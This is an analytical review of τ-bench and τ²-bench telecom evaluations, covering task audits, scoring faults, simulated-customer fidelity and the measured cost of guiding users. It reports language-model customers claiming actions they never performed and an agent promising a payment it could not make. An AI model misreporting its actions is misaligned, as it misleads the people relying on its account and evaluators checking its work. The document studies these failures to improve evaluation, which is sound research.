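Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, propose a way to score how a conversation is conducted as well as its outcome. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it completes the task through a faulty procedure. Their method compares what the agent observed, what it told the customer and what it did, and rates usefulness, efficiency, quality of interaction and procedural integrity. A serious procedural violation disqualifies the run, whatever its outcome. For example, a telecom agent that repaired a phone without identifying the customer could be disqualified. Cao and colleagues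 tested the method on the original τ-bench, where the customer has no tools, so a telecom version would also have to examine the customer's actions.

Some evidence supports concentrating on changes to the environment. In a statistical analysis of τ-bench conversations, *SABER* (2025) separates actions that change data from those that only read it. Each additional deviation in the data-changing actions reduced the odds of success by 55% to 92% in airline tasks and by 87% to 96% in retail tasks, depending on the model. But τ-bench defines success largely by the final database, so wrong changes were almost bound to predict failure. The result can't show that unnecessary read-only steps are harmless to a customer who has to carry them out.

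### Audits of the tasks and checks

Auditors have found many errors in this family of benchmarks, mostly in the single-control domains. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy or ambiguous descriptions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which the customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the others cost. The agent made every expected change and correctly gave the total for the remaining flights as $708. It still failed because the answer key gave $1,628, which included reservations the customer had asked to cancel. The paper lists the task under retail, although it concerns flights. Telecom tasks scored on the phone's state avoid this kind of error because they are not scored against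 a stated total.

The developers released τ³-bench, with corrections to the older tasks, on 18 March 2026, according to Barres's website. Sierra writes that the corrections cover airline, retail and telecom, and credits many of them to outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and to contributions from users, including several from Anthropic. The changes remove incorrect expected actions, clear up ambiguities and tighten some criteria. Future AGI, a software vendor, puts the total at more than 75 task fixes. Sierra doesn't say in its announcement how many are in telecom, so their effect on dual-control scores is unknown. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, τ³-bench is version 1.0.0, so Yang and Shi's version came after the corrections.

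One audit that covers the telecom code, *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), compares the documentation of tools with what the tools do when run. In τ²-bench it found, among other defects, a documented precondition that the code doesn't enforce. It also examined how far a faulty tool could affect scores. Telecom tasks check the tool for adding data to a line through task-specific assertions, so the auditors could identify exactly which tasks depended on it. Airline scoring compares the whole database, so they had to count all 50 tasks as exposed to a defect in the cancellation tool. Exposure doesn't mean that any score was wrong, but the defects in both tools remained in the version they examined.

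*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a fault in the scoring program of the original τ-bench. The program resets the data and replays the reference solution to determine the correct final database, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. The benchmark still computes its own result correctly. However, Chen's separate software read the database again after the conversation had ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work, and an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check.

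To correct the results, Chen replayed the recorded tool calls from 4,320 retail conversations on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents' scores fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and the agent with the highest original score dropped to third place. Chen also tested the scoring code in the airline domain, but not telecom. These figures don't justify lowering published τ-bench or τ²-bench scores, because the error arose only when other software scored the conversations a second time. They show a risk of building a new evaluation system around an existing benchmark, as several groups have done with τ²-bench.

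Chen also describes an audit by Gao and Zhou of 300 completed retail runs in τ³-bench, after the March corrections. In 24 of them, the reward did not match the recorded actions. Some of these mismatches may be legitimate, since an agent can reach the right final state by an unexpected route. Someone has to read the conversations to decide which ones are, and in telecom they would have to follow the customer's actions as well as the agent's.

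## How the simulated user is instructed and where it fails

The language model that plays the customer receives general guidelines, the scenario for its task and, in telecom, its tools. The guidelines are the same for every task, except that Barres and colleagues leave out the rules on tools for retail and airline tasks. The scenario gives the reason for the call, what the customer does and doesn't know, and how the customer should behave. John Smith's scenario, for example, includes his name and number and an instruction to show mild frustration after the first suggestion that doesn't work.

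### The rules for the customer

Barres and colleagues instruct the simulated user to disclose information gradually, as the agent asks for it, and to paraphrase its scenario instead of quoting it. Without these rules, the user could put the whole scenario into its first message and leave the agent with little to find out. One simulated customer, John Smith, opens with his complaint and gives his name and number only when the agent asks him to identify himself. Some real callers give their account number in the first sentence and then list everything they have already tried, much of it irrelevant. The benchmark barely tests whether an agent can pick out the relevant details from an opening like that.

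The customer may use a tool only at the agent's request, so that it doesn't repair the phone alone. If it doesn't know which tool the agent means, it should ask a clarifying question, and the agent then has to send another message to explain. Some scenarios allow exceptions to the rule on requests. In John Smith's scenario, he may make another call if the first one doesn't return the phone's updated status, so an unrequested call isn't always a breach.

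If the agent asks for several actions at once, the customer must reply that it can do only one at a time. Without this rule, the agent could send five steps and not know which ones the customer had completed. But the rule also penalises instructions that most people could follow, such as turning off airplane mode and then restarting the phone. In the published call, the agent twice asks John Smith to change something and then check the signal. He doesn't object, because the output of the first tool call already shows the signal.

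The simulated user must base its reports on what its tools return and treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown. These rules are meant to stop it from reporting a repair that never happened or inventing a payment method that contradicts the database. They also remove a common difficulty of telephone support, where people misread screens and confuse one setting with another. A simulated user that makes such a mistake has disobeyed its instructions, and a language model's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

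The simulated user decides when the conversation ends. It writes one signal when it has achieved its goal, another when the agent has transferred it to someone else, and a third when the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue. These signals prevent an endless exchange of thanks. However, the simulated user has no signal for giving up, and John Smith's instructions are to keep following the agent's guidance even when a suggestion fails. A simulated user that signals too early can also cause the task to fail by ending the conversation before the repair is finished.

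A simulated user can keep to its task and still not sound like a person. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested assistant models prompted to play users making general requests to AI assistants. The models usually conveyed the task, but their messages were unusually polished and exhaustive. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of these models, at least one of three detection programs classified the messages as a real user's in only 10.2% of conversations.

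### What the annotators found

Barres and colleagues checked how well the simulated user kept to its role in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. Two annotators reviewed each conversation, with access to the customer's instructions and the full log of messages and tool calls. They judged each customer turn on four criteria:

- whether it followed the general guidelines
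- whether it followed the scenario
- whether it used the tools correctly
- whether it continued the conversation naturally and consistently

An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for instance because the simulated customer contradicted its own goal. All other errors counted as benign.

| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
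| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The original table omits the number of retail conversations, but 20 errors at a rate of 40% imply 50 conversations. Barres and colleagues' figures show three critical errors in telecom, and the main text also gives the rate as 6%, but they write in the table's caption that there were none.

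An appendix describes one of the three, in which the agent offers to transfer the simulated user to a human, and the user accepts and writes the transfer signal in the same message. The conversation then ends before the agent can make the transfer. All eight telecom errors were premature transfer signals like this one, and Barres and colleagues count them as critical only if the task required the transfer. The annotators recorded no telecom errors in which the simulated user invented a reading, used the wrong tool or forgot a limit in its scenario.

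The errors in the older domains were more varied. In airline, the simulated user broke the rules on how a conversation should proceed in 19 of the 47 errors, invented or misstated details in 15, left out a condition from the scenario in 11 and ended the call too early in two. One traveller was supposed to ask for a human if the outbound flight was unavailable, but agreed to a search for other flights and ended the conversation. In retail, the user broke the conversation rules in 11 of the 20 errors, left out a condition in four, ended the call early in three and invented details in two.

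The counts depend on how strictly the annotators read the instructions. In the published John Smith call, turning off airplane mode doesn't restore the signal, so the customer should show mild frustration. He only reports the missing signal and asks what to try next, which a strict annotator could count as a benign error. Barres and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed.

### Whether the tools explain the lower error rate

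Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the domain's design, in which the mock phone and its tools limit what the simulated user can do. This is plausible, because a simulated user that has just read "SIM invalid" from a tool has less need to make something up than one that must answer from a written description.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the three domains also differ in subject and task style. In one retail scenario, Ivan Hernandez asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If he can't do that, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. A telecom customer typically wants the phone to work and sets perhaps one condition. With fewer conditions to remember, the simulated user would probably forget fewer of them even without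 tools.

The sample is also too small to support a firm claim about critical errors, the ones that distort an agent's score. Telecom had 3 and retail had 6 in 50 conversations each, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in total errors, 8 against 20, is larger than chance would usually produce.

A direct test would keep the tasks and change only the user's tools. Evaluators could give retail customers an order page and a payment app, or run the telecom tasks with the phone's state written into the scenario. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tried user tools in the airline or retail domains.

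### Scoring the customer separately from the agent

The benchmark's reward doesn't depend on whether the simulated customer follows its instructions, so *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) separately scores how well the customer follows the general guidelines and the scenario. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria, each based on a passage in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations. The final set has 2,141 criteria, 634 of them for telecom.

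The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of conversations in which the simulated user meets every criterion that applies:

UFS = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N,

where f_i is 1 if the user meets all the criteria in conversation i and 0 if it fails any of them. The measure is strict. A user that met each of six criteria 95% of the time, independently, would have a score of only 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

Jain and Sandhu group the errors into four families:

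- **Premature disclosure:** the customer volunteers information, runs ahead of the diagnosis or recites its scenario.
- **Lack of grounding:** the customer invents personal details or a phone state, or claims an action it didn't take.
- **Goal deviation:** the customer stops too early, accepts an outcome its scenario rules out or abandons its goal.
- **Missed information:** the customer withholds something the agent asked for or skips a requested action.

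One experiment used 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and seven models as the simulated customer. Averaged over four domains, the agent's success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. Two agents' leaderboard scores could therefore differ by 15 points only because their evaluators used different simulated users.

The table gives the agent's success rate in telecom and the customer's fidelity in three of the domains.

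| Model playing the customer | Agent's telecom success | Telecom fidelity | Airline fidelity | Retail fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5% | 71.1% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 47.4% | 84.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.7% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| Gemma 31B | 91.2% | 78.1% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 89.5% | 25.4% | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89.5% | 32.5% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
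| Gemma 26B | 83.3% | 58.8% | 80.0% | 86.8% |

All seven models had their lowest fidelity in telecom, although the gap was negligible for GPT-4.1 mini. Average fidelity was about 55% in telecom, 78% in airline and 82% in retail. Barres and colleagues found the opposite order, with telecom the most reliable domain. The number of criteria doesn't explain the reversal, since telecom has slightly fewer per task than the other domains.

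The two studies differ in what they count and which models they test. Premature disclosure is the most common error in *UserProxyBench*, but it is not among the eight telecom errors that Barres and colleagues list. Their annotators may have overlooked small disclosures, or GPT-4.1 may have made fewer of them than the models in *UserProxyBench*. In either case, giving a simulated user tools does not ensure that it follows its instructions.

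There is only weak evidence that tools limit how much a careless customer changes the outcome. The agent's success rate varied by 13 points across customers in telecom, compared with 28 in airline and 30 in retail, but most of that difference comes from GPT-5.4 mini. Without it, the ranges are 13 points in telecom, 12 in airline and 17 in retail.

### Errors that the reward does not detect

In *UserProxyBench*, the agent succeeded in about 91% of telecom conversations. In about 40% of all telecom conversations, it succeeded even though the simulated customer had broken its contract, so roughly 43% of the agent's successes involved a breach. Across all domains, the figure was 24.4%.

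In one successful call, the simulated user, Qwen3.6 35B, added to its opening message, "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," so the agent no longer had to ask who was calling. Premature disclosures like this accounted for 480 failures across all domains and reduced the agent's success rate by an average of only 4.3 points. The direction of the effect varied between models and domains, and the median effect was slightly positive. Goal deviation was less common, with 134 failures, but reduced the success rate by an average of 51.5 points.

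Premature disclosure changes what the agent has to do even when the result is the same. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed too much. The average number of agent turns also rose with the customer's fidelity (a correlation of 0.955), although the comparison covers only seven models.

How much this weakens the benchmark depends on what the customer gives away. When the customer volunteers John Smith's phone number, the agent skips one routine question but learns nothing about the fault. A customer that checks the SIM card unasked and reports the result does part of the agent's diagnosis. The total of 480 includes both kinds of case, so a telecom fidelity of 47% doesn't mean that more than half of the results are invalid.

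Invented actions are more serious. In another successful telecom call, Gemma 26B told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode, but it never called the tool, and the phone's later readings still showed airplane mode on. The same model, playing a customer who couldn't send pictures, said that a message had gone through, although the last check had failed and no later result supported the claim. The grounding rule forbids these mistakes, and the customer could have used its tools to find the true answer. The tools also make such errors easy to find, because the log shows whether the customer made a call before reporting its result.

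Jain and Sandhu used this advantage to check their own grading. They compared the changes that customers made to their phones with the changes expected in each task's solution, without a language model as judge. Of the 658 telecom conversations they could check, 54 lacked an expected change, and in 23 of those the customer had still passed every criterion. Some of the missing changes may be the agent's fault, since a customer shouldn't act without a request. However, in 20 of the 54 conversations, the grader had applied a criterion directly relevant to the missing change and still passed the customer. Counting the missing changes would alter the telecom scores by 0.9 to 7 points but not change the models' ranking.

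Other parts of the method need outside confirmation. The same model wrote and graded the criteria, each customer model attempted each task once, and one author did all the manual checking. The ranking also depends on which errors count. Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6 35B moves from sixth to third and Gemma 26B falls from fourth to last. Evaluators who care most about truthful reports would therefore choose a different customer model from those who care most about gradual disclosure.

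Cost also matters because a benchmark or training run can need thousands of simulated customers. Jain and Sandhu recommend using the cheapest model that reaches the fidelity the evaluator requires. Gemma 31B averaged 84.5% fidelity across the four domains at about 1.75 cents per conversation. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 86.4% at about three times the price. Sonnet 4.6 cost more than ten times as much as Gemma 31B and was less faithful.

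### Rewriting the customer's guidelines

Better guidelines can prevent some errors without a better model. After analysing failed conversations, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the simulated customer's guidelines in *InfoPO*, a paper mainly about training agents to ask useful questions. Common problems included the customer ending the conversation too early and misusing its tools.

The telecom instructions require the simulated customer to carry out a requested action promptly and to run the relevant check before answering any question about the phone. The customer must do one diagnostic step at a time and report any tool that fails. It may end the conversation only when it has fully achieved its goal. If the scenario requires "excellent" internet speed, for example, the customer must not stop when a test shows "good". Airline and retail customers get a separate set of instructions.

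Kong and colleagues tested the new guidelines with the same trained agent and GPT-4o mini as the customer. The average success rate over the three domains rose from 17.3% to 20.3%. With the original guidelines and GPT-4.1 as the customer, it was 21.5%, so the new guidelines raised the success rate about 70% as much as the stronger model did. They don't give separate telecom results for this comparison.

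Some of the gain may come from the customer being easier to help rather than from fewer errors. The telecom guidelines also include an instruction to be helpful and cooperative, and the published text omits the rule on gradual disclosure. A higher success rate alone therefore doesn't show that the simulation is more accurate.

### Two Japanese versions with different prompts

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) compares two Japanese versions of the benchmark, and the comparison raises a similar problem. The first version has Japanese names, prices in yen and a translation reviewed by humans. The second relies mainly on machine translation and follows the method of *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages and can translate the conversation, the tools and the domain material separately. GLM-5.2 plays the customer in both versions.

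*SEATauBench* includes extra instructions for both the simulated user and the agent. In telecom, the customer must call an available tool instead of describing the action in words, the mistake Gemma 26B made with airplane mode. The agent must ask the customer in plain language to carry out actions on their phone, and must not try to call the customer's tools itself.

The table shows telecom success rates for seven of the 14 agents that Yano and colleagues tested on both versions.

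| Agent | J-tau | Version made with the SEATauBench method |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.0% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.6% | 79.5% |
| llm-jp 4.1 8B | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.4% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 33.6% | 28.4% |

Eleven of the 14 scored higher on the version with the extra instructions. Yano and colleagues think the instructions on user tools are the likely reason, but their comparison can't separate the effects of the customer's and agent's prompts.

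Some of the failures on J-tau suggest that the agent's prompt matters. A small Gemma model tried to run the customer's speed test itself, received an error and never recovered. In another call, GLM-5.2 told a customer with an unpaid bill that it would make the payment, which only the customer could do. It had no tool for this, and it then transferred the customer to a human. The extra agent instructions address this confusion about who has which tools.

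Yano and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol attribute each failure by two strong agents to the agent, the customer or the evaluation software. On J-tau, these agents failed in 19 of 684 telecom conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol attributed two of those failures to the customer. The weaker agents gained most from the other version, but Yano and colleagues don't report the causes of their telecom failures. An instruction inherited from the original benchmark also helps explain Kimi K3's low score on J-tau. It calls for output in JSON, a structured data format, and in Japanese this often led the model to send the customer JSON instead of ordinary sentences. When Yano and colleagues removed the instruction, the model's telecom score rose from 67.0% to 84.8%.

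An experiment in the retail domain gives cleaner evidence about the customer's prompt. J-tau gives the customer general guidelines in Japanese. The other version gives them in English, with an added instruction to converse in Japanese. Yano and colleagues replaced J-tau's guidelines with the English ones and left its scenarios unchanged. The number of failures attributed to the customer fell by roughly half or more for all five agents tested. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, it fell from 36 to 12 of 342 conversations. In most of the customer failures on J-tau, the customer ended the conversation too early, and only the general guidelines specify when to end it. Retail customers have no tools, but telecom customers depend on the same kind of stopping rule.

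How a benchmark handles broken output also affects scores. According to Yano and colleagues, the original software treats an empty reply or a malformed tool call as a technical fault, retries up to three times, and then leaves the conversation out of the average. Yano and colleagues instead count the conversation as a failure if the agent produced the broken output, and discard it if the simulated user did. With this change, the score of Qwen3.5 4B on the English telecom tasks fell from 98.7% to 52.0%, while that of GLM-5.2 fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%.

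## How the cost of guiding a user is measured

In June 2025, Barres and colleagues measured how much worse agents perform when they have to work through a user. They ran the telecom tasks of τ²-bench with and without a user, alongside the first tests of all three of the benchmark's domains. The models they tested are now old and their scores are out of date, but the comparison is still the main evidence on how much agents' performance drops when they have to guide a customer through a repair.

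### The first scores

Barres and colleagues tested four models as the agent: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, the reasoning model o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 played the customer in every conversation. Each agent attempted each task four times at a temperature of 0, which reduces random variation by making a language model pick its most likely next word.

GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini all did better than GPT-4.1 in telecom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 49% and o4-mini 42%, although elsewhere the paper gives around 50% for all three. GPT-4.1 mini beat the larger model it was derived from, which suggests that general ability wasn't the only thing that determined the telecom scores.

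Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same single-attempt success rate in telecom and airline, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k grew. Telecom therefore had more tasks that it solved on some attempts but not others.

The customer may cause this inconsistency, because a long repair conversation has many points at which two runs can diverge. The published results can't confirm this, because Barres and colleagues compare the modes only by pass^1. If pass^k fell just as steeply when the agent worked alone, the customer would not be the cause.

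### The three modes

The comparison uses three versions of the telecom tasks:

| Mode | Who operates the phone | What the agent receives besides the policy | What the agent must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The customer | Only what the customer tells it | Diagnose the fault and guide the customer |
| No-user | The agent | A ticket with the complaint and the condition for success | Diagnose the fault and repair it |
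| Oracle-plan | The customer | The correct sequence of tool calls for both sides | Guide the customer through a known repair |

No-user mode removes the need to communicate, and oracle-plan mode removes most of the need to diagnose. Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in all three modes.

Moving from no-user to default mode lowered GPT-4.1's pass^1 by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Adding these drops to the default scores gives no-user scores of about 52% for GPT-4.1 and 67% for o4-mini. The drops are closer in relative terms, at 35% and 37% of the no-user scores. The drop in points was larger for o4-mini mainly because its no-user score was higher.

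The most cautious calculation treats the four runs of each task as a single observation. With 114 tasks, this gives a standard error of four to five points for each score and about six points for each drop. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either drop, but it could easily explain the seven-point difference between them.

GPT-4.1 failed about 48% of the tasks when it had every tool and no user to guide, and o4-mini failed about 33%. Diagnosis and repair were therefore already a large obstacle for these models, and guiding a customer made the tasks considerably harder. These results support a weaker claim than the conclusion by Barres and colleagues that coordination and communication are critical bottlenecks "over pure reasoning capabilities".

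In its announcement, Sierra attributes the drop to the difficulty of collaboration and says that agents must model the user's context and cognitive load. The experiment only compared having a customer with not having one. It didn't vary the user's context or cognitive load, so it can't show which part of dealing with the customer caused the drop.

Both models did better in oracle-plan mode than in default mode, and o4-mini gained more than GPT-4.1. Barres and colleagues take this larger gain as a sign that o4-mini makes better use of a correct plan. They give the oracle-plan scores only in a bar chart and describe the direction of the effect in the text.

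### Why the differences can't be added up

Barres and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML still lists separating reasoning errors from communication and coordination errors among the benchmark's contributions. A simple model shows why the no-user gain can't be read as the share of failures due to communication, or the oracle-plan gain as the share due to reasoning.

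Suppose an agent finds the right repair with probability r and guides the customer through it with probability g, and that the two are independent. In default mode it must do both, so

default = r × g, no-user = r, and oracle-plan = g.

For GPT-4.1, r is 0.52 and r × g is 0.34, so g is 0.34 / 0.52, or about 0.65. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 0.42 / 0.67, or about 0.63. The model then divides each agent's default-mode failures into three groups:

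| | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default score | 34% | 42% |
| No-user score | 52% | 67% |
| Implied chance of guiding successfully | 65% | 63% |
| Tasks failed through guiding alone | 18% | 25% |
| Tasks failed through reasoning alone | 31% | 21% |
| Tasks failed through both | 17% | 12% |

Tasks in the last group would still fail if the customer were removed, because the agent would choose the wrong repair. They would also fail if the agent were given the right repair, because it would not guide the customer successfully. Neither gain includes these tasks, so the two gains add up to less than the total number of failures.

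The apparent cost of guiding also depends on which problem the evaluator removes first. Removing the customer from GPT-4.1's default mode raises its score from 34% to 52%, a gain of 18 points. Under the model, giving it the plan first would raise the score to 65%, and then removing the customer would raise it to 100%, a gain of 35 points. The 18-point gain is the cost of guiding for an agent that often misdiagnoses the fault, and the 35-point gain is the cost for an agent that always knows the repair.

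The experiment contradicts the model in one respect. The model predicts that the plan would help GPT-4.1 by 31 points and o4-mini by 21, because GPT-4.1 had more reasoning failures to avoid, but Barres and colleagues found that it helped o4-mini more. Either the two abilities are not independent, or the plan does more than replace the diagnosis.

The second explanation is plausible. An agent that already knows the repair can skip most of the diagnostic questions, which shortens the conversation. It also knows which function the customer should use and can word its request to match. The plan therefore also makes guiding easier, so a model that used it well would gain more than it would from avoiding reasoning failures alone.

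A second experiment supports this reading. Barres and colleagues wrote another version of the troubleshooting guide, called the workflow policy, meant to set out the steps for each kind of complaint in more detail. Its printed text is almost the same as the original, so the main difference is probably the decision graph for each complaint. The workflow policy slightly improved both models' scores in default and no-user modes but lowered them in oracle-plan mode.

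Barres and colleagues suggest that a second set of directions confused an agent that already had the correct sequence of actions. If so, the agent in oracle-plan mode was still reading the policy and trying to reconcile it with the plan. The format of the guide would not have affected an agent with no reasoning left to do, so failures in this mode can't all count as failures of communication.

### Long repairs, complaints and customers

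Both models succeeded less often on tasks that required more actions. In default mode, they almost never completed tasks with more than seven. Scores were higher overall in no-user mode, but the gap narrowed from about 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. Barres and colleagues infer that communication is not the only bottleneck in long repairs.

This is correct, but the narrower gap doesn't mean that guiding matters less in a long repair. Once the default score is near zero it can't fall much further, so the gap shrinks along with the no-user score. For example, suppose an agent working alone gets each action right 85% of the time, and that working through a customer lowers this to 68%. The cost per action is the same however long the repair is, but the gap still narrows in long repairs:

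| Actions required | Agent alone | With a customer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 46% | 26 points |
| 4 | 52% | 21% | 31 points |
| 8 | 27% | 5% | 23 points |
| 12 | 14% | 1% | 13 points |

These percentages are invented, but they follow the pattern that Barres and colleagues describe for longer tasks. In the last row, having to guide the customer lowers the agent's success rate by only 13 points, but that is more than nine-tenths of the tasks it could have solved alone. A proportional loss therefore describes long repairs better than a difference in points.

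In no-user mode, GPT-4.1 did better than o4-mini on tasks with ten or more actions, although o4-mini was better overall. Only picture-message tasks require that many actions, so this reversal is based on a small number of tasks.

Results by complaint followed the same trend. All four models failed more often on mobile data and picture messages than on loss of service. Barres and colleagues attribute this to the conditional, multi-stage reasoning that the harder complaints require. Those complaints also need more actions on average, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the problem type from that of the repair length. The models' ranking also varied by complaint, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing better than o4-mini on mobile data but worse on loss of service.

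The customer's character affected scores less predictably. The "easy" customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who uses a phone daily and confirms each instruction. The "hard" customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is easily flustered and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. Agents tended to score higher with the easy customer, as expected. But they scored no better with customers who had no description than with the hard customer, and sometimes scored worse.

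Barres and colleagues take this as a reason to test agents with well-defined customers. The result may also be due to chance. The generator assigned the three customer options to tasks at random, which leaves about 38 tasks in each group, and the groups may differ in how hard their faults are. No-user scores for the same groups would help settle this, because the customer's character can't affect an agent that never talks to a customer. A better test would be to run every task with all three customers.

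### What else changes when there is no customer

The no-user agent starts with an advantage because its ticket includes the customer's details and the condition for success. The default-mode agent has to ask for the details and may never hear the condition. In another task, the customer wants a speed test to show "excellent", so an agent that stops at "good" fails. Under the policy, however, anything below "excellent" counts as slow, so a careful agent can work out the target without the ticket.

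In no-user mode, the agent also reads every status screen itself, whereas in default mode it gets the customer's summary. The 18- and 25-point drops therefore combine the effects of relying on the customer to carry out the repair and to describe the result. A support agent who could see the customer's screen remotely would rely on the customer only for the repair.

Some of the drop comes from the simulated customer's mistakes, which can't happen in no-user mode. The 6% rate of critical errors in telecom comes from conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both roles, as it did in its default-mode runs. Such errors could therefore account for about 6 points of its 18-point drop. But the rate is based on only 50 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. At 16%, the customer's errors would account for nearly the whole drop.

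Which model plays the customer can also affect scores more than an error count suggests. In Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom*, a third-party table of results, HyperCLOVA X 32B Think solved 65.1% of telecom tasks with GPT-4.1 as the customer and 92.3% with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 as the agent scored almost the same with either customer (80.9% and 81.2%). The table doesn't explain the contrast, and other settings may have differed between the runs. If the change of customer caused HyperCLOVA's 27.2-point gain, it had a larger effect than removing the customer altogether had on GPT-4.1's or o4-mini's score in 2025.

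Default-mode conversations are also longer, and language models often do worse when they receive information a piece at a time. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues that tested 15 models on six kinds of task. The models' performance fell by an average of 39% when a simulated user revealed the task over several turns instead of all at once. Those users had no tools, so a similar loss could occur in telecom even if guiding a customer were easy.

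One suspected cause is that a model's early misunderstandings stay in the conversation and influence its later replies. *Agentic Context Management* tests a remedy in which a second model summarizes the task from the user's messages alone, and the conversation restarts from that summary. On a set of difficult programming tasks, this raised the success rate from 15.8% to 64.4%. On a small set of τ²-bench telecom tasks, no version of the method beat leaving the conversation intact, and the default version scored 7 to 12 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

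The result is weak evidence that old misunderstandings are not the main problem in telecom. The remedy may also have discarded information the agent needed. When the experimenters deleted all of the agent's earlier turns, every model's success rate fell to 0%, because those turns held the results of its tool calls. An agent in the middle of a repair has to remember what it has already looked up, tried and ruled out.

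Finally, a no-user agent can't confuse its own tools with the customer's. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes a telecom prompt in which the developers instructed the agent three times to guide the user through the steps and not to perform the user's actions itself. Confusing the two sets of tools lowers the default score but has little to do with how well an agent diagnoses faults or explains repairs.

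### A cleaner comparison

Laban and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to separate these effects. One of its control conditions joins all the pieces of a task into a single message, so the model receives the same information and only the way it arrives changes. A telecom version could likewise change one thing at a time while keeping the tasks, the policy, the customer model and the message limit the same:

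| Condition | How the agent learns of the complaint | Who operates the phone | Who sees the phone's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-user | Ticket | Agent | Agent |
| Conversation only | Customer | Agent | Agent |
| Shared screen | Customer | Customer | Both |
| Default | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The drop from the first condition to the second would measure the effect of having to get the complaint through conversation. The next drop would measure the effect of having the customer carry out the repair, and the last would measure the effect of depending on the customer's reports. As with the oracle plan, the size of each drop would depend partly on the order of the changes. Testing all combinations, including those with a customer whose complaint the agent already has in writing, would show how much the order matters.

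A scripted customer would help isolate the simulated user's mistakes. It could carry out any request that clearly matches one function and return the phone's full output. Comparing the agent's scores with the scripted customer and with a language model as the customer would show how much of the drop comes from selective reports and errors. The scripted customer wouldn't interpret vague instructions, so evaluators would have to decide in advance which requests count as clear.

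Evaluators could also assign each failure to a cause before comparing the modes. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) separate failures in airline and retail conversations into those caused by the agent, the user and the environment. For the two strong agents that Yano and colleagues examined in telecom, a language model attributed 15 of the 19 failures to the agents, two to the customer and two to the evaluation software. A drop calculated only from the agents' failures would better measure their ability to guide users.

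Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-mode comparison using models from 2026, though the tools exist and the cost is modest. The documentation for AISBench, a toolkit for running benchmarks, lists no-user mode as an option and describes it as isolating reasoning ability. Barres and colleagues paid about 14.5 cents per conversation with GPT-4.1 in both roles. At that rate, four runs of all 114 telecom tasks in default mode would have cost about $66.

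In their lay summary for ICML 2026, Barres and colleagues still say that the best current assistants solve only 34–49% of the new tasks and lose about 20% when they must guide a user. Neither figure describes the leading models of 2026. Yano and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 scores 98.2% on the English telecom tasks in default mode. Its no-user score can't exceed 100%, so guiding the customer can lower its score by at most 1.8 points on these tasks. Repeating the comparison would be more informative with weaker models or with only the longest repairs.

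### How guidance fails

Barres and colleagues had annotators mark the customer's errors but didn't sort the agents' failures by kind. The size of the drop therefore comes from one experiment, while the evidence on what goes wrong comes from published conversations and later work with other models.

In the published John Smith call, the agent's first question about the phone was too narrow. If the agent had asked him to read out everything on his status screen, it would probably have learned of both faults at once.

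Bundled instructions cause a different kind of delay because the simulated customer will do only one step at a time. An agent that sends three steps in one message loses an exchange and has to start again with a single step.

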